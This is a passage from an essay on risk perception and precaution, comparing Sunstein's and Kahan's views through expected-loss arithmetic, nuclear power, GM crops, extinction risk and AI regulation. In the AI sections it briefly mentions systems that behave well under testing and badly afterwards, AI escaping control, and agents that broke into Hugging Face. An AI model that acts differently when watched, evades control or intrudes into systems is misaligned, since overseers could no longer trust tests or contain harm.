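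These results weaken Sunstein's explanation of the errors more than his case for ignoring them. When two groups disagree about whether carrying handguns makes people safer, at least one is wrong, however carefully its members have reasoned. Kahan's side has the better argument about what to do once the facts are clear, because cost-benefit analysis can't determine how much a society should care about its descendants. But a value doesn't deserve respect just because someone holds it. Kahan himself gives the example of the fear of catching HIV from a surgeon, which in some people expresses disapproval of those they associate with AIDS.

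### When the fearful choice is the better one

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose that a new technology has a probability p of causing a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The government can allow its release now or order a year of testing. The year costs $10 billion in lost benefits, and testing prevents half of the possible disasters. The expected loss is the sum of each cost multiplied by its probability. In billions of dollars:

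loss if released now = p × 5,000

loss if tested first = 10 + 0.5 × p × 5,000

| Chance of disaster without testing | Released now | Tested first | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 35 | Testing |
| 0.4% | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 0.1% | 5 | 12.5 | Release |

Someone who ignores probability and thinks only about the disaster will always choose testing, which is right only when the chance of disaster is above 0.4%. Someone who treats all small chances as zero will always choose release, which is wrong when the chance is above that threshold.

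The chance of disaster may itself be uncertain. Suppose half the experts say 1% and half say 0.1%, and the government has no reason to trust one group more. The average is 0.55%, so testing has the lower expected loss. Testing remains better as long as the 1% estimate has more than a one in three chance of being correct.

The possible mistakes also differ in size. An unnecessary year of testing wastes at most $10 billion. If the true chance of disaster is 5%, the expected loss from releasing the technology untested is $115 billion higher than from testing it. A cautious intuition can therefore be a good guide when the possible loss is very large and nobody knows the odds. Sunstein makes a similar exception, saying that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case, a rule known as maximin. Taken literally, however, maximin would forbid almost any action that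 could conceivably lead to disaster, and banning a technology is sometimes such an action.

The case for testing also depends on assumptions that a frightened person may not think to check. With a 1% chance of disaster, release has an expected loss of $50 billion, and testing loses its advantage if any of these is true:

- The tests are poor and prevent only a tenth of disasters, which raises the loss with testing to $55 billion.
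- The delay helps a careless rival to release something similar, adding 0.4 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The loss is again $55 billion.
- The year of testing turns into ten years at the same annual cost, and the loss rises to $125 billion.

### Nuclear power

Critics of public fear often cite nuclear power. *Fear Itself* (Reason, 2011) summarises the argument of Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser that the United States overreacted to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The accident released too little radiation to cause any detectable increase in cancer. Yet construction of new nuclear plants stopped for 30 years, and the coal plants that utilities built instead probably did far more damage to health. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose regulation, and its summary simplifies the history.

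The accident did lead to stricter rules. American regulators demanded better operator training, redesigned control rooms and emergency plans. Utilities had to alter reactors already under construction, and interest on their loans accumulated during the delays. Fear was only one reason for the new rules. Investigators had found that a valve had stuck open and that confusing instruments had misled the operators, so some of the changes corrected real faults.

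The American nuclear industry was also in trouble before the accident. Utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Construction costs were already rising. Utilities completed dozens of unfinished reactors in the years after 1979, but the market for new ones disappeared.

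France kept building reactors throughout the 1980s, although its citizens had seen the same accident on the news. The country had a state-owned utility, standardised designs and little coal or oil of its own. Public fear apparently does more damage to an industry that is already financially weak, but no simple comparison can show how much of the American decline fear caused.

The harm from replacement fuels depends on that share. A rough estimate would be:

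extra deaths = electricity lost because of fear × share replaced by coal × extra deaths per unit from coal

The last term is large because coal smoke causes heart and lung disease every day, while serious reactor accidents are rare. Standard estimates put coal's death toll per unit of electricity far above nuclear power's, even when Chernobyl is counted. The other two terms are much less certain, because some cancelled reactors were meant to meet demand that never appeared, and gas replaced some of the rest.

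Germany is a clearer case. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it closed eight of its 17 reactors within months. The reactors were already built, so neither construction costs nor interest rates can explain the decision. Germany had already planned to give up nuclear power eventually, but the accident brought the date forward. The country then burned more coal and gas than it would have with the reactors running.

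The damage from avoiding a technology also depends on what other rules allow. *Modelling Socio-Environmental Sensitivities* (Moran Jay, Howard and colleagues, 2014) used an economic model of Britain's energy system. In one scenario, called DREAD, Britain avoided large-scale technologies that might be unsafe. Every scenario had to cut carbon emissions by 80% by 2050, so the model couldn't replace reactors with ordinary coal plants. Avoiding the feared technologies raised the cost of the energy system, though a scenario in which the public put nature first raised it more. The model can't predict what Britain would do, but it suggests that if a country strictly limits pollution, the damage from avoiding feared technologies would be mainly financial.

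People identified a real danger in nuclear power but gave it too much weight compared with the dangers of coal. They tended to compare a nuclear plant with no plant, when the alternative was often another kind of power station. Still, their fear may have contributed to nuclear power's good safety record. Western reactors have had relatively few serious accidents partly because regulators made their owners build thick containment structures and backup cooling systems, and some of those precautions might have been weaker without public pressure.

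### Genetically modified crops

Europe's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops shows what happens when a precaution has no clear end. GM soya began arriving in Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Ministers had said for years that beef was safe, so many Europeans were unwilling to trust officials who said the same about GM food.

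The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. It then required a safety assessment of each crop and a label on foods with more than 0.9% GM content. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the approval delays had broken trade rules. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban the cultivation of approved crops, and more than half of them did so in at least part of their territory. Spain grows some insect-resistant GM maize, but most European countries grow no GM crops commercially.

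In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no sign that the GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The environmental effects have been more mixed. Insect-resistant crops have generally allowed farmers to spray less insecticide, but heavy use of one weedkiller on crops engineered to tolerate it has produced weeds that also tolerate it.

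European consumers probably lost little by rejecting GM food, since they had plenty to eat. People elsewhere may have lost more. In 2002 the Zambian government refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage, citing risks to health and to its exports. European attitudes were one reason among others, since a country that sells food to Europe has to take them seriously.

Caution was easier to defend in 1998, when people had been eating GM crops for only a few years. A pause sacrifices fewer benefits than a permanent ban and gives researchers time to learn more. But the European rules stayed strict long after the evidence on food safety had improved. Meanwhile, the EU imported large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock, so Europeans were eating meat from animals raised on crops that many of their governments wouldn't let farmers grow.

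Kahan's argument explains part of this persistence. Some opponents dislike corporate control of seeds or think that engineering food is disrespectful to nature, and feeding trials can't resolve either objection. Labeling accommodates these values fairly well, because people can then avoid the product without stopping everyone else from buying it. But individuals can't opt out of the effects of a reactor accident or an AI system that escapes control.

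### Too little fear

People also neglect dangers that deserve more attention. Sunstein describes a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to 1.25%, or 1 in 80. Regulators have to add up small risks across a population in a similar way. A 1 in 500,000 chance of death is hardly worth one person's attention, but in a country of 200 million people it means about 400 deaths.

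Extinction may be the most important case. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst, but most also judged the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead to be greater than the difference between 80% dead and everyone dead. They were apparently thinking mainly about the number of victims.

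The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for the opposite answer in a similar thought experiment. If a fifth of humanity survives, civilisation may recover and billions of people may live in later centuries, but if nobody survives, that future is lost. More participants saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and even more did in a scenario where the survivors' descendants would have an extremely good future. So the participants' initial answer seems to come partly from not thinking about future generations, rather than from a firm belief that they don't matter.

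Judging the loss of the first 80% of humanity to be greater than the loss of the remaining 20% isn't necessarily an error, because some philosophers hold that people who never exist lose nothing. Nor does it show indifference to extinction, since a person can make this judgment and still want governments to spend heavily on preventing both losses. But if future generations do count, people who rely on a quick intuition will greatly underestimate the loss from extinction, and a much smaller probability of it would justify precaution.

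Fear also fades even when the danger hasn't changed. More people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, but the number then falls steadily as memories recede. Fear of new technologies can likewise decline as people get used to them. In *AGI imagined*, Zilberman (2026) predicts that the public will probably see less risk in AI as it becomes familiar and part of social institutions. In this account, lower perceived risk, along with monitoring and training in social norms, would provide a basis for giving advanced systems more autonomy. The prediction is theoretical, but caution could plausibly weaken in this way.

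Some of that reassurance would be justified, since safe use is evidence of safety. But it is weak evidence about rare failures. If a system causes a disaster once in every 1,000 uses on average, there is an 82% chance of no disaster in the first 200 uses (0.999²⁰⁰). Most users would regard it as safe by then. AI developers also keep replacing their systems, so people may be relying on experience with an older model that could do much less.

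### Whether people fear the right AI systems

People are right to see machines that kill as dangerous, since an autonomous weapon that makes a mistake or is stolen could kill many people. But such machines are only a small part of the problem. If lawmakers regulated only machines that look dangerous, they would leave out the agents that broke into Hugging Face and any system that a company uses only on its own computers.

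Lay people also think about risks other than robots. Brauner's German respondents saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI. But the strongest political demands so far have been about data centres, and restricting those does little to prevent misuse.

Sunstein's criticism that people overestimate danger is harder to apply to AI than to arsenic, because it requires a better estimate to compare theirs with. Toxicologists have at least a rough estimate for arsenic, while AI experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. The public also doesn't seem to think extinction is likely, so its support for caution can't rest entirely on overestimating that risk.

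The uncertainty also doesn't show that lay people give the risk the right weight. A risk that nobody can calculate could still be very small. Kahan's defence is also weaker for AI than for nuclear waste, because people with very different values all want to survive. They mostly disagree about whether a system could become dangerous and whether its developers could stop it. Technical knowledge should help answer these factual questions, but many of the people who have it work for the companies that want to build the systems.

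### Testing, delay and rivals

Testing before release is the precaution most like the favourable case in the example. Most voters support it. It costs less than a ban, it targets the systems themselves, and developers can proceed once they meet the standard. Its value depends on whether the tests find the dangerous failures, and some systems may behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Testing before release also comes too late if the developer has already used the system internally or someone has stolen a copy.

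The two histories also suggest that a pause "until the technology is safe" needs a standard of evidence and someone with the authority to say when a developer has met it. Otherwise, the pause may last as long as Europe's restrictions on GM crops. They also suggest that regulators need to consider what people will use in the meantime. If a rule delays a medical AI that makes fewer mistakes than doctors, patients will suffer from the doctors' mistakes, just as people near coal plants suffered from the smoke.

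Fear can also lead people to support building dangerous systems faster. In Jungherr's survey, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to let armies use it, possibly because they worried about what rivals would do. This reasoning can be sound when another country will build a system anyway and take less care, since waiting may only let that country build it first.

But the rival can reason the same way. Suppose each of two countries has a 1% chance of causing a global disaster if it works carefully and a 3% chance if it rushes. When both are careful, the total risk is about 2%. One country can gain a lead by rushing, which raises the total to about 4%. If the other then rushes too, the lead disappears and the risk rises to about 6%. Both countries are then in more danger than if neither had feared falling behind. An agreement to test would serve them better, provided each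 could check that the other was keeping to it.

Even if ordinary people can't estimate any of these percentages, defenders of lay intuition can argue that the possible loss is enormous and perhaps permanent, while a period of testing is a comparatively small burden. The people who know most about the systems also profit from releasing them, and everyone else bears the risk without having agreed to it. In those circumstances it is reasonable to make developers show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies already have to do with medicines.

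A critic can accept all of this and still distrust the intuition as a guide to policy. "Don't build that" doesn't help anyone decide which systems to test, how to test them or when to stop. It applies as easily to a useful product as to a dangerous one, and it doesn't account for the people the product would have helped. Fear of nuclear reactors lasted for decades and helped keep coal plants open, although hardly any protesters were asking for more coal.

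The critic's objections are mostly about how to write the rule, while the defender's argument is mostly about whether to have one. For AI, the case for relying on public intuition is therefore much stronger when voters demand independent testing of the most powerful systems than when they choose the tests. The case is weakest when a frightening event leads voters to demand whatever rule is easiest to picture.
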